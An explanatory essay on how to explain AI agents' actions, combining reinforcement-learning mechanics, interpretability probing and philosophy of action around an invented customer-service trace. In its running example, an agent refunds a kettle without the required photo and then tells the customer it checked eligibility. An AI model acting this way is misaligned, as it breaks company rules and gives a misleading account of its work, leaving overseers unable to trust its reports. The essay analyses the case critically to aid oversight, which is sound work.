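# Explaining what AI agents do: action traces, reasons, and behaviour learned without deliberation

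## What is an action trace, and what does it mean to learn a behaviour without deliberating?

An AI agent pursues a task over several steps by acting, observing the result and acting again. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that generates text. The agent uses outside software through tool calls, which are structured requests that a program can execute, such as a database query with its arguments. Agents edit code, search the web and handle customer-service requests this way, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Overseers, the people who approve, supervise, audit or investigate this work, often need to know why an agent took a particular step. An employee asked that question can usually name some consideration that counted in favour of the step. There may be no such consideration behind an agent's step, because training can make a step likely without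 anything that resembles weighing the options. The problem belongs partly to explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine behaviour understandable to people, and partly to the much older study of skill and habit in philosophy and psychology.

### The agent loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. A program around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt, so it also serves as a log of the run.

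Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write such a run as a sequence:

τ = (s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, a_1, o_1, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes (including tool calls) and o_t is the observation that comes back. The agent's policy, π(a_t | s_t), is the learned mapping from that state to the probability of each possible action. For language-model agents, the context, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, is a convenient stand-in for the state. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early method for mixing reasoning with tool use, makes the policy depend on this context. The context is easy to store because it is text. The numerical activations inside the network are also part of what produced the action, but ordinary logs leave them out. An action trace is the recorded part of the sequence,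 which consists of the actions, the observations and any reasoning text.

How much of the trace an overseer can read depends on what access they have. In Codex, tool calls and their outputs are sent as plain text, but the model's reasoning is sent as a short summary plus an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted, so outsiders can no longer read all of the agent's input. Customers see even less. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, hides the exchange between agent and tools from the simulated customer, who sees only the agent's messages.

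The trace below is invented, but its form is close to that of a τ-bench retail task. In it, a customer asks for a $40 refund on a damaged kettle.

| Step | Action | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Look up the customer | Account found |
| 2 | Look up the order | Kettle, $40, delivered 34 days ago |
| 3 | Read the company's refund policy | 30-day limit, with an exception for damage shown in a photo |
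| 4 | Issue the refund, without asking for a photo | Refund completed |
| 5 | Write to the customer: "I've checked that you are eligible." | None |

The customer sees step 5 and the money. A supervisor with the full trace also sees that the agent had the refund rules in its context before step 4, but no photo. Neither can see whether the rules affected step 4. The trace would be the same whether the agent registered the exception and treated the customer's word as good enough, or issued the refund simply because refunds usually followed policy lookups in its training data, regardless of the rules' content.

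### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that from knowing how. Knowing that is knowledge of facts, such as the fact that the limit is 30 days. Knowing how is the ability to do something, such as tie a knot or calm an angry customer. Ryle argued that some intelligent action must happen without prior theorising. Consulting a rule is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly, since one has to pick the rule that fits the case. If every intelligent act consisted of consulting a rule and then applying it, each consultation would require an earlier one, and nobody could ever start.

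Ryle thought such action could still be intelligent. He distinguished skill from habit, which is formed by drill and produces the same performance every time, whereas a skilled person adjusts to the case at hand and learns from mistakes. This suggests a test that doesn't require the agent to have an inner monologue. We can change the delivery date from 34 days ago to 340, or the complaint from damage to a change of mind, and see whether step 4 changes. If the agent issues the refund regardless, its behaviour is closer to habit than to skill.

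Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, which a person can state, from procedural knowledge, which shows up in performance. John R. Anderson's "Acquisition of Cognitive Skill" (1982) gives an account of how declarative knowledge becomes procedural. A new clerk, for example, holds the refund rules as facts, recalls them one at a time and works out what they imply for each customer. Practice turns these facts into condition-action rules ("if the order is late and the item is damaged, request a photo"), so the clerk no longer has to recall them. Rules that regularly fire one after another merge into a single larger rule, and further practice strengthens the rules that work. The clerk becomes fast, stops rehearsing the policy and sometimes even has trouble stating it.

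In Anderson's account, the statement comes first and the habit develops from it. An agent's training need not follow that order or include the statement at all.

### How training produces action habits

*Large Action Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how to train an agent to operate Microsoft Word. The team first trained a model of seven billion parameters on 76,672 pairs of tasks and written plans, drawn from sources such as help pages and WikiHow. The model could then write out the steps for highlighting a sentence, but on held-out tasks that required it to choose the actual clicks and keystrokes, it got every step right in 35.6% of cases. The team next trained it to imitate successful runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each run was a series of states paired with the actions GPT-4o took in them. Task success rose to 76.8%. Some of that increase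 presumably comes from the model learning the format of an action, which the plans never showed it, but the model trained only on plans is still a clear example of "knowing that" without "knowing how".

Imitation raises log π(a_t | s_t), the log-probability of the demonstrated action in the state where the demonstrator took it, and the calculation does not use the demonstrator's reasons for taking it.

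Reinforcement learning drops the demonstrator and lets the agent learn from the outcomes of its own runs. The standard tool is the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters so as to increase expected reward:

E[ Σ_t A_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

- E is the average over runs that the current policy generates.
- Σ_t adds up the steps of a run.
- A_t is the advantage of the action at step t: how much better things went after it than one would have expected from that state. It can be negative.
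- π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took.
- ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, so ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction that most quickly makes that action more probable in that state.

A small example shows how this changes step 4. Suppose the agent can either refund or request a photo at that step, and these options have numerical scores R and P. The probability of refunding is e^R / (e^R + e^P). Both scores start at 0, so the probability is 0.5. The agent refunds, and the run goes well, with an advantage of +1. The gradient of the log-probability of refunding is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for R and −0.5 for P. A training step of size 1 therefore moves the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, which raises the probability of refunding to 0.73. A second such run raises it to 0.82.

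Two numbers have changed, and the agent now refunds more readily. The update did not need a stored reason, or a representation of the 30-day limit. Nor does the formula rule these out. A large network might earn its reward by learning to compare 34 with 30, and the same gradient would strengthen that comparison. What the expression guarantees is only that, on average, actions with positive advantage become more likely. (Imitation fits the same pattern, with A_t fixed at 1 and the demonstrator's runs in place of the agent's own.)

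What an agent learns then depends heavily on what assigns the credit and how finely. For their last training stage, Wang and colleagues built a reward model, a second network that scores actions. They labelled every step of a successful run +1 and every step of a failed run −1, and trained the agent on the resulting scores. Task success rose from 79.3% to 81.2% after this stage. Under such labels, an improper step in a successful run earns the same credit as the steps that made the run succeed. The measure of success can also be coarse. The τ-bench reward checks whether the final database matches the correct one and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. As Yao and colleagues point out, an agent that processes a return without the confirmation the rules require can still receive the full reward. τ-bench is a test, not a training set, but training on a similar reward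 would reinforce the kettle refund whenever a refund was the expected outcome, with or without a photo.

### Controllers, tool callers and reasoning models

The clearest case of action without deliberation is a control policy that uses no language, such as a network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) call an agent reactive if it responds to stimuli one action at a time with no model of the world, and deliberative if it keeps such a model and uses it to plan ahead. They describe model-free reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds no predictive model of its surroundings, as a leading way to produce reactive behaviour. The trace of such a controller contains states and actions but no reasoning.

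Language models trained mainly to emit tool calls are often called large action models. Georgievski and Aiello (2025), in *Initial Steps in Integrating Large Reasoning and Action Models for Service Composition*, write that these models "often rely on learned patterns of behaviour" and may reason and plan poorly in complex situations. Papers use the name differently. *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) reserves it for models that run multi-step workflows rather than make a single function call, whereas Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *xLAM*, apply it to a family that includes models specialised in function calling.

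Some of the habits these models learn have nothing to do with the task. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the order of the tools in their training data so that the model would not overfit to that order. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that the developers of Hammer, another function-calling model, masked function names after finding that models relied on the naming conventions in their training data.

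In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for a habit of this kind inside Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They switched off its reasoning text so that its first output token shows whether it is calling a tool or replying in words. Changing one verb in a coding request from "write" to "discuss" flipped the choice. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with neutral wording and 0.004 with verbs like "discuss". When they removed the template that shows the format of a tool call, the model almost never called a tool. When the template was the only scaffolding, the probability was close to 1 whatever the verb. So the formatting instructions set up a default of calling a tool, and certain words in the request suppress it.

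The team kept only prompt pairs in which the verb flipped the choice, which makes the effect look stronger. But they also extracted the difference in the network's activations between the two kinds of prompt and tested it in long customer-service runs with many tools. Subtracting this difference stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. Step 1 of the kettle trace, the customer lookup, could be partly due to a default like this one.

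A reasoning model writes before it acts. In ReAct, Yao and colleagues did this by adding any piece of language to the agent's set of actions. They define a thought as an action that doesn't change the environment or return an observation. A thought does join the context, where it can shift the probabilities of everything that follows, so it matters whether the model writes before or after it acts. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) compares two ways to train a model that acts on what it sees. "Think-then-act" follows the gradient of log p(d | v, p, r), where d is the decision, v the visual input, p the prompt and r the written reasoning. "Decide-then-explain" follows the gradient of log p(d | v, p), and the reasoning comes afterwards, too late to affect the decision. The message at step 5 of the kettle trace also came after the decision, so it did not lead to the refund.

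If a thought is an action, training shapes it like any other action. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 runs that had ended in correct answers, and the models learned to reproduce the thoughts along with the tool calls. Reinforcement learning can also reward the words of a thought just as it rewards the tool call that follows. A model can therefore learn to write "Let me check whether this order qualifies" out of habit, just as it can learn to issue refunds out of habit. Whether such text reports what caused the model to act is a separate question. There is also no clear line between tool callers and reasoning models. The training format for xLAM has a field for a thought beside the tool calls, and the Word agent outputs a plan along with its actions.

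Habit differs from deliberation in whether the weighing affects the choice, which is a matter of degree. One way to measure this is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, to predict the choice before the model has written anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted with high accuracy, before the first word of reasoning, whether two reasoning models would call a tool. These early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Two other papers found weaker early signals when the model reasons. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that chooses whether to intervene or hold back. With reasoning switched off, probes could predict the choice almost perfectly from the prompt onward, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With reasoning on, the early score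 was 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text of the request. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) examines Qwen3-4B, one of the two models that Esakkiraja and colleagues probed, and finds that the signal for an unnecessary tool call is faint at the end of the prompt and strong by the end of the reasoning (an average precision of 0.083 against 0.676).

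These findings may be compatible because they concern different choices. A prompt can almost completely determine whether the model calls a tool without determining whether the call is wasted. If so, a single run can contain some steps that were nearly certain before any reasoning began and others that the reasoning determined.

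## What could count as a reason for an action nobody deliberated about?

People can act for reasons without deliberating. A driver brakes because the light has turned red, even if she never weighed braking against driving on. A prompt can nearly settle an AI agent's tool call before the model writes any reasoning, and it may then be a mistake to look for the agent's reason. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about what makes an explanation like the driver's true. Their accounts set different conditions for saying that the agent acted for a reason in step 4 of the kettle trace, where it refunded $40 without asking for a photo.

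### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "counts in favour of" an action. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the action happened. Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, and infidelity would hardly favour killing her anyway, so he has no normative reason. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she was unfaithful.

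The three come apart at step 4 too, depending on details that the trace leaves out:

| Version of step 4 | What favours the refund | What the agent acts on | What explains the refund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The kettle is broken and the agent takes the customer's word for it | The damage | The damage | The agent treats the report as true |
| The kettle is fine and the agent takes the customer's word | Nothing | The supposed damage | The agent treats the report as true |
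| The kettle is broken and the agent refunds after every policy lookup | The damage | Nothing | Training made refunds likely after lookups |

In the last version, there is a good reason for the refund, but the agent does not issue it for that reason. Someone who glances at a stopped clock and leaves for an appointment is in a similar position. The clock may happen to show the right time, but on one influential view the actual time did not guide her, and she was just lucky.

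The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good about doing so. His disposition explains what he does, but he doesn't seem to act for a reason. An AI agent that issues a refund after every lookup is much like him. Many philosophers conclude that a motivating reason must seem to the agent to favour the action. Others object that animals and small children seem to act for reasons without any idea of what a reason is.

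Normative reasons can also conflict. The damage favours the refund, but the missing photo counts against it. Some normative reasons are also facts the agent could not have known. The philosopher Judith Thomson described a person who flips a light switch at home and, through a freak coincidence, burns a neighbour. The burn counts against flipping the switch, even though the person could not have known it would happen. Similarly, the refund can be right given that the kettle was damaged but wrong given the information in the agent's context, so an auditor should record the two verdicts separately.

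### Davidson: reasons as causes

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson gave what became the standard account of motivating reasons. On this account, a person acts for a reason when the action is caused by a pro-attitude, such as a desire, and a belief that the action will serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes that Gus can give him one. He also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would make the trip sensible, but his reason for going is the haircut. Davidson argued that the only difference between the two pairs is that the first caused the trip. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have to find another difference, a problem known as Davidson's challenge.

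The challenge applies directly to traces. By step 4 the agent's context holds a report of damage, a refund policy, and probably an instruction to be helpful. Each could make the refund look sensible, but their presence in the context doesn't show which of them mattered. Davidson's account doesn't require the agent to deliberate, though, only that the belief and the pro-attitude exist and cause the action.

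For a belief and desire to be someone's reason for an action, it isn't enough that they cause it. Davidson himself described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The belief and desire fit the movement and caused it, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

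Step 4 could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the network represents the exception for damage, and this representation causes the refund, but only because any strong activity after a policy lookup triggers the refund call. A representation of a flat ban on refunds would have triggered it too. The representation's content favours the refund, and the representation causes the refund, but not because of that content.

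Some replies add the condition that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's hands fail this condition because they would not have moved differently if the rope had been stickier or if he had noticed a safety latch. Harry Frankfurt replies that the cause must keep guiding the movement while it happens. No reply has won general agreement. Davidson admits in the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) that in his 1963 paper he hoped sufficient conditions for intentional action could be stated, and that his later work contradicts this hope. The sensitivity condition is still useful to an overseer because it replaces a puzzle about causal chains with something they can check, namely whether the behaviour would change if the circumstances did.

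Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe an agent built with the beliefs and desires that Davidson's account requires. Its beliefs are probabilities over the hidden states of its world, and its desires are preferences over what it will observe. It chooses actions that it expects to bring preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty. In their example, the agent is in a T-shaped maze, where it can go left, go right or consult a cue, and may end up with cheese or a shock. A refund agent built this way would store a probability that the kettle was broken and a preference for correct refunds, and it could ask for a photo much as the maze agent consults the cue. An overseer could then read the agent's primary reason, Davidson's name for the belief and desire together, from the stored numbers.

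Language-model agents have no such labelled components. To confirm that an agent has a Davidsonian reason, a researcher would have to find one internal state that works like the belief that the kettle is broken and another that works like a preference, such as a preference for following the rules. Changing either state should then change the refund in the way that state's content predicts. Gong and colleagues did part of this by altering activations to switch tool calls on and off. They found a cause of tool calls in general, which is much less specific than a belief about a kettle.

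Most philosophers now think that a motivating reason is not a mental state. When Othello deliberates, he thinks about Desdemona, not about his own beliefs. Likewise, the reason to give a refund is the broken kettle, not the pattern of activation that represents a broken kettle. A researcher who finds the pattern has found part of the explanation, but the candidate for the motivating reason is what the pattern represents.

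### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, proposed a different mark of intentional action in *Intention* (1957). An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that requests a reason for acting. In her example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why repeatedly, he could answer that he is operating a pump, then that he is pumping water into a house, and then that the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing and the purpose of the action as previously described. If he sincerely replies "I was not aware I was doing that", the action is not intentional under that description.

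The same event can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another. Step 4 can be described as issuing a refund, waiving the photo requirement, or costing the company $40. The agent might have issued the refund intentionally without being aware that it was waiving the requirement. The waiver broke the rules, so an auditor should ask about that.

Asking an agent afterwards why it did something is a limited test of whether it knew what it was doing. Anscombe held that people know what they are doing without observing it. A person has to look at the board to know what someone else is writing, but not to know what she is writing herself. A language model that answers questions about step 4 has step 4 in its context, and it could probably answer just as fluently about a trace pasted in from another agent. The question can also supply the knowledge it is meant to test. The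 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who is asked "Why are you doing that?" learns from the question that she is doing it. Similarly, the question "Why did you waive the photo requirement?" contains the information that there was a requirement and that the model waived it.

Anscombe's chain of answers also describes an order of means and ends, which an overseer can test without questioning the agent. If steps 1 to 3 were means to a correct refund, the agent should change them when they stop serving that end. For example, if the order lookup returns the wrong order, the agent should search again. If it refunds the wrong order instead, it was only following a sequence of steps, even if it writes that its purpose was a correct refund.

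### Why deliberation cannot always come first

Ryle's regress is the older argument against the view that intelligent action must begin with deliberation. It works against any theory in which consulting a rule is a separate act that can itself be done intelligently or stupidly.

Ryle's argument doesn't work against a theory on which a rule can guide action without being consulted. Carl Ginet gave the example of someone who turns a doorknob. Her action shows that she knows turning it will open the door, but she doesn't stop to formulate the thought. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson used this example in "Knowing How" (2001) to argue, against Ryle, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. If they are right, an agent could carry the refund rule as information and act on it without writing it out. Ryle's argument shows that the agent need not have consulted the rule before step 4, but it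 leaves open whether the agent used the rule or only a habit.

In "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use a regress argument to show that acting for a reason cannot always require prior deliberation. A woman who stops to compare two insurance policies because they are expensive is deliberating, and she is doing so for a reason. If acting for a reason always required prior deliberation, she would first have had to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that the problem remains even if the deliberation only has to be possible. They conclude that people must be able to respond to reasons in ways that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. There is then little ground for thinking such responses are rare, and deliberation becomes a valuable tool that people use through these more basic capacities.

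The regress would stop if some deliberation just started, for no reason, as when a worry sets someone thinking. But then a process that responds to no reasons would confer reasons on everything that follows it, which is hard to believe. The argument seems to prove that people can act for reasons without deliberating. It doesn't prove that any particular undeliberated act is done for a reason, since some, such as hiccups, are not.

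A reasoning model's chain of thought is itself a series of outputs from the policy, and the model doesn't deliberate about each word before writing it. If those outputs can respond to reasons, then so can a tool call made without deliberation, at least in principle. Otherwise, adding a chain of thought before the tool call won't make the call responsive to reasons.

### Must the agent endorse its reason?

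On Christine Korsgaard's stricter view, a person acts for a reason only if she recognises a consideration as a reason and this recognition moves her. Korsgaard imagines a man whose conditioning makes him put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. A belief and a desire cause his action, but the action is mad. Conditioning could just as well have made him put the coin in a drinks machine. That would be the correct thing to do, but he would be no more rational, because he still wouldn't see the connection himself. People often have a similar worry about trained agents, that even their correct actions are only conditioning that turned out well.

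Peter Railton pointed out that conditioning could also produce the recognition. If blind conditioning disqualifies the action, it should also disqualify the judgement that something is a reason. The person would then need to recognise her recognition, which starts another regress. Korsgaard answers that some principles, such as taking the means to one's ends, are part of what acting is. Anyone who acts already follows them, so they need no further endorsement.

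That reply leads to a dilemma that looks hard to escape. If following such a principle means recognising it as a reason, the regress continues. If it doesn't, a principle can guide a person without her recognising it as a reason, and it's no longer clear why responding to ordinary reasons should require that recognition. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* suggests a middle position, in which a person responds to the justifying force of a consideration without judging it to be a reason. This position requires a controversial theory that explains in other terms what normative reasons are.

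J. David Velleman has a different worry, that the right kinds of mental states can cause behaviour without the agent taking part. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he describes meeting a friend to settle a small dispute and finding himself making sharper and sharper remarks until they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had produced a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had driven the remarks. Velleman argues that full-blooded action needs another motive, a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which strengthens whichever motive has the better reasons behind it.

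This is a motive, not another judgement, so it avoids Railton's regress. Researchers could also look for such a motive in an artificial agent. The evidence would be a general mechanism that favours well-supported actions in refunds, coding and search; suppressing it would make the agent act on poor grounds in all three. But Velleman was describing action at its fullest, and people often act for reasons without meeting that standard. Step 4 could therefore have a reason even if no such mechanism helped produce it.

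### Dreyfus, McDowell and skilled coping

Hubert Dreyfus held that at the highest level of skill people stop acting on reasons and respond directly to the situation. He and his brother Stuart had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master. Dreyfus also cited Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who began to miss easy throws when he had time to think but still made the hard ones.

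John McDowell replied in "What Myth?" (2007) that rationality doesn't have to be detached thinking. He accepts that reflection can wreck a throw, but claims that a person's conceptual abilities are at work in the unreflective act itself. In another paper he describes a walker who turns right at a signpost without thinking about it. She might show that she responded to the sign as a reason just by being able to say afterwards why she turned.

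Dreyfus is right that skilled action often involves no reflection, and McDowell can agree, which narrows their dispute to whether such action still involves concepts. The cases of Kaplan and Knoblauch don't show that concepts play no part, because a player too busy to reflect may still be using what he knows about forks and pins. McDowell's evidence, that the agent can give a reason, transfers badly to language models. Training on vast amounts of text lets a model produce a reason for turning right whether or not the signpost affected what it did. People sometimes do this too. Dreyfus's preferred evidence, how finely behaviour adjusts when the situation changes, is better for language models.

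### Candidates for artificial agents

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the least demanding way to attribute reasons to an artificial agent. The observer assumes that a system is rational, works out what it should believe and want given its position, and predicts what it will do. Dennett's example is a programmer who said of a rival chess program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the program explicitly represented this thought, but the description could be used to predict its play. For step 4, the evidence would be successful prediction in new cases. The attribution is justified if "it wants to satisfy customers within the rules" predicts what the agent does with toasters, gift orders and a rewritten policy, and a simple account based on habit doesn't.

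Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of behaviour, so finding a pattern doesn't establish which mechanism produced it. Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, note that a learned agent may be unaware of the rationale for its own behaviour. They trained simulated agents by reinforcement and turned their runs into short event sequences. One sequence drawn from wood-chopping matched new runs of chopping and new runs of a weather-response behaviour equally well. Because the sequences alone were ambiguous, they wanted the observer to infer rationales by analogy with familiar cases.

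Another candidate is the action's selection history, since the behaviour exists because of what it achieved. An agent in the simulation is rewarded for eating a chicken, but a nearby animal will eat the chicken first if it sees the agent pick up the knife. The agent learns to kill the animal before going for the chicken. Stacy and colleagues compare the agent to a cuckoo, which must get rid of the other occupants of its nest to survive. Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale, because nobody has to represent it.

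To confirm that step 4 has such a rationale, a developer would retrain the agent with a reward that gives no credit for refunds without a photo and see whether it stops issuing them. Finding such refunds in successful runs would not be enough, since coarse rewards also give credit to steps that contributed nothing. Even a confirmed history leaves the content of the rationale vague. If every broken item in training came from a polite customer, the developer cannot tell from the history whether the agent learned to give refunds for damage or for politeness. The rationale also explains why the agent has the disposition, but that does not make it the agent's reason for refunding this kettle.

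The psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people explain one another's behaviour, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) applies Malle's scheme to AI. Malle found that people explain intentional acts by giving reasons ("the kettle was broken"), the causal history of those reasons, or factors that enabled the act to succeed, such as permission to issue refunds. Causal history includes things like upbringing or mood, and for an AI agent it would include training. For unintentional behaviour, such as a sneeze, people give only causes.

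Different interventions separate these:

- **Reasons:** vary what the customer reports or what the policy allows, and see whether the refund follows.
- **Causal history:** compare versions of the model from before and after a stage of training.
- **Enabling factors:** take away the permission. An agent that still tries to issue the refund, and fails, was relying on the permission only to succeed.

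In Malle's scheme, a causal history is the history of a reason. If the agent did not take step 4 for a reason, "training made refunds likely" gives only a cause, and the refund is in the same class as the sneeze. An explanation that mentions only training, even an accurate one, therefore does not show that the agent acted for a reason.

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, proposes a stricter test. Behaviour counts as action if it can be explained both by its mechanism and by reasons that one can reasonably attribute to the agent. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind of explanation, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. The reasons must be coherent but need not be good. Hooker contrasts this view with Dennett's, which he reads as attributing freedom only where behaviour is too complex to explain mechanically. On Hooker's view, an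 engineer could predict every move of a household robot and still treat it as an agent.

In Hooker's example, a robot doesn't wash the dishes and explains that its joints are rusting and its mechanic advised it to avoid water until they have a rustproof coating. Hooker thinks that if such conversations routinely go well, it's rational to regard the robot as an agent. That was perhaps a demanding test in 2018. Language models now hold such conversations easily, so the test depends almost entirely on whether it's reasonable to attribute the stated reason to the robot. Checking that would mean looking at the mechanic's records, then applying the coating and seeing whether the robot goes back to washing the dishes.

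Hooker also holds that unethical reasons are incoherent, and that unethical behaviour therefore isn't really action. An auditor has good grounds to leave this claim out, because it would mean that a calculating fraudster has no reasons, when those reasons are what investigators need to know.

His treatment of habit is more useful. He argues that people spend little time deliberating but still exercise agency in habits such as driving, because they choose when to get behind the wheel. Michael Bratman's work on planning supports a similar point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view that an intention settles a question in advance so that a person can stop deliberating about it. An agent that wrote "check the rules, then refund if eligible" at the start of a run may inherit a reason for step 4 from that plan, but only if the plan controls the step. If someone edits the plan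 to read "request a photo first" and the agent refunds as before, the plan did not supply the reason.

### The counterfactual test

Most of these candidates lead to the same kind of evidence, namely evidence about whether the agent would have acted differently if the consideration had been absent. Some philosophers who reject Davidson's causal theory use this test to answer his challenge. For example, Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it without the flavour but not without the health benefits, then health was her reason.

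For a policy that assigns probabilities, the test compares the original context x with a context x′ that differs in one consideration:

Δ = π(refund | x) − π(refund | x′)

A large positive Δ means that the refund depended heavily on the consideration. The choice of x′ depends on the question being asked because, as Miller stresses, people who want an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. To explain why the agent gave a refund instead of refusing, x′ should change the grounds for refunding, but to explain why it gave a refund instead of requesting a photo, x′ should change whatever made the photo seem unnecessary.

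Here is how three imaginary agents, all of which would have produced the original trace, respond to changes in the run:

| Change | Applies the exception but takes the customer's word | Refunds any reported damage and ignores the rules | Refunds after every policy lookup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered 20 days ago | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Delivered 340 days ago | Refund | Refund | Refund |
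| Customer simply changed their mind | No refund | No refund | Refund |
| Policy has no exception for damage | No refund | Refund | Refund |
| Attached photo shows an intact kettle | No refund | Refund | Refund |

Changing only the delivery date does not help tell the agents apart. Everybody qualifies at 20 days, and the exception for damage has no end date, so even the agent that applies the rules refunds after 340 days. The date matters only if the complaint changes too. For example, a customer who changes their mind should get a refund after 20 days but not after 34. Deleting the exception separates the agents much better, because only the one that uses the policy text stops refunding. A photo of an intact kettle has the same effect. A photo of a broken one would probably change little, since the agent already refunds without a photo.

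When an agent's choices are partly random, it is harder to tell whether a single action depended on a particular feature of the context. Suppose the agent refunds with probability 0.82 in the original context and 0.30 once the exception is removed, so Δ is 0.52. Suppose also the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and refunds if the number is below the probability. The original run ended in a refund, so its number was below 0.82. If the number was between 0.30 and 0.82, removing the exception would have changed the outcome. If it was below 0.30, the agent would have refunded anyway. The first case covers 0.52 / 0.82, or about 63%, of the refunds. The other 37% did not depend on the exception, although their traces look identical. Unless someone logged the random draw, an overseer can only give the probability that a particular refund depended on the exception.

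The test can also miss a real reason when another reason would have led to the same action. Larry might have gone to Gus for the cream soda if he hadn't wanted a haircut, in which case removing that desire wouldn't stop the trip. Similarly, an agent with another reason to refund, such as a goodwill clause, would still give the refund if the exception were deleted. The remedy is to remove the considerations in combination as well as one at a time.

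More often, the test counts something as a reason when it isn't one. The tool-call template in Gong and colleagues' experiment would pass, but nobody would say that the template was the model's reason for calling a tool. Deleting any sentence from a prompt may also shift the probabilities a little, so a fair comparison also deletes an irrelevant sentence, such as one about gift wrapping. A word can also act as a trigger. If the agent gives a refund both when the prompt says "the kettle is damaged" and when it says "the kettle is not damaged", it is responding to the word "damaged" rather than to the damage, which is the same problem as in the climber example.

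An action's dependence on a consideration is only part of what makes that consideration a reason. The consideration must also favour the action, at least from the agent's point of view, and the action must keep tracking the consideration's meaning when it is reworded, negated or applied to new cases. An agent that gives refunds for items described as "cracked", "leaking" or "won't switch on", refuses them for items described as "not damaged", and changes course when the policy changes is responding to damage and to the rules about damage. Whether it also deliberated is a separate question. A critic who shares Korsgaard's view could still call this very good conditioning. But Railton's regress suggests that human reasons rest on something similar, and an overseer can at least test for this responsiveness. Computing such dependence for policies that produce no words is a further technical problem.

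### Explaining an action and justifying it

An explanation of an action identifies what brought it about, while a justification identifies what counts in its favour, whether or not that had any influence. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a character called Galahad, who is busy with a pointless activity that he mistakes for an effective means to his indefensible ends. His reasons explain what he does, but nothing justifies it. When the agent that refunds after every lookup happens to refund a broken kettle, the damage counts in favour of the refund but doesn't explain why the agent gave it.

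The message at step 5, "I've checked that you are eligible", reads as a justification, but a poor one under the company's rules because there was no photo. It explains step 4 only if checking the rules made a difference to that step.

An overseer needs the justification for some decisions and the explanation for others. Whether to reverse the $40 refund depends on whether it was justified, which a supervisor can settle by asking the customer for a photo now, without studying the agent. But before letting the agent handle the next thousand refunds, the supervisor needs to know why it issued this one, because an agent that refunds after every policy lookup will also pay customers who simply changed their minds.

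## How can behaviour be explained when the agent produces no words?

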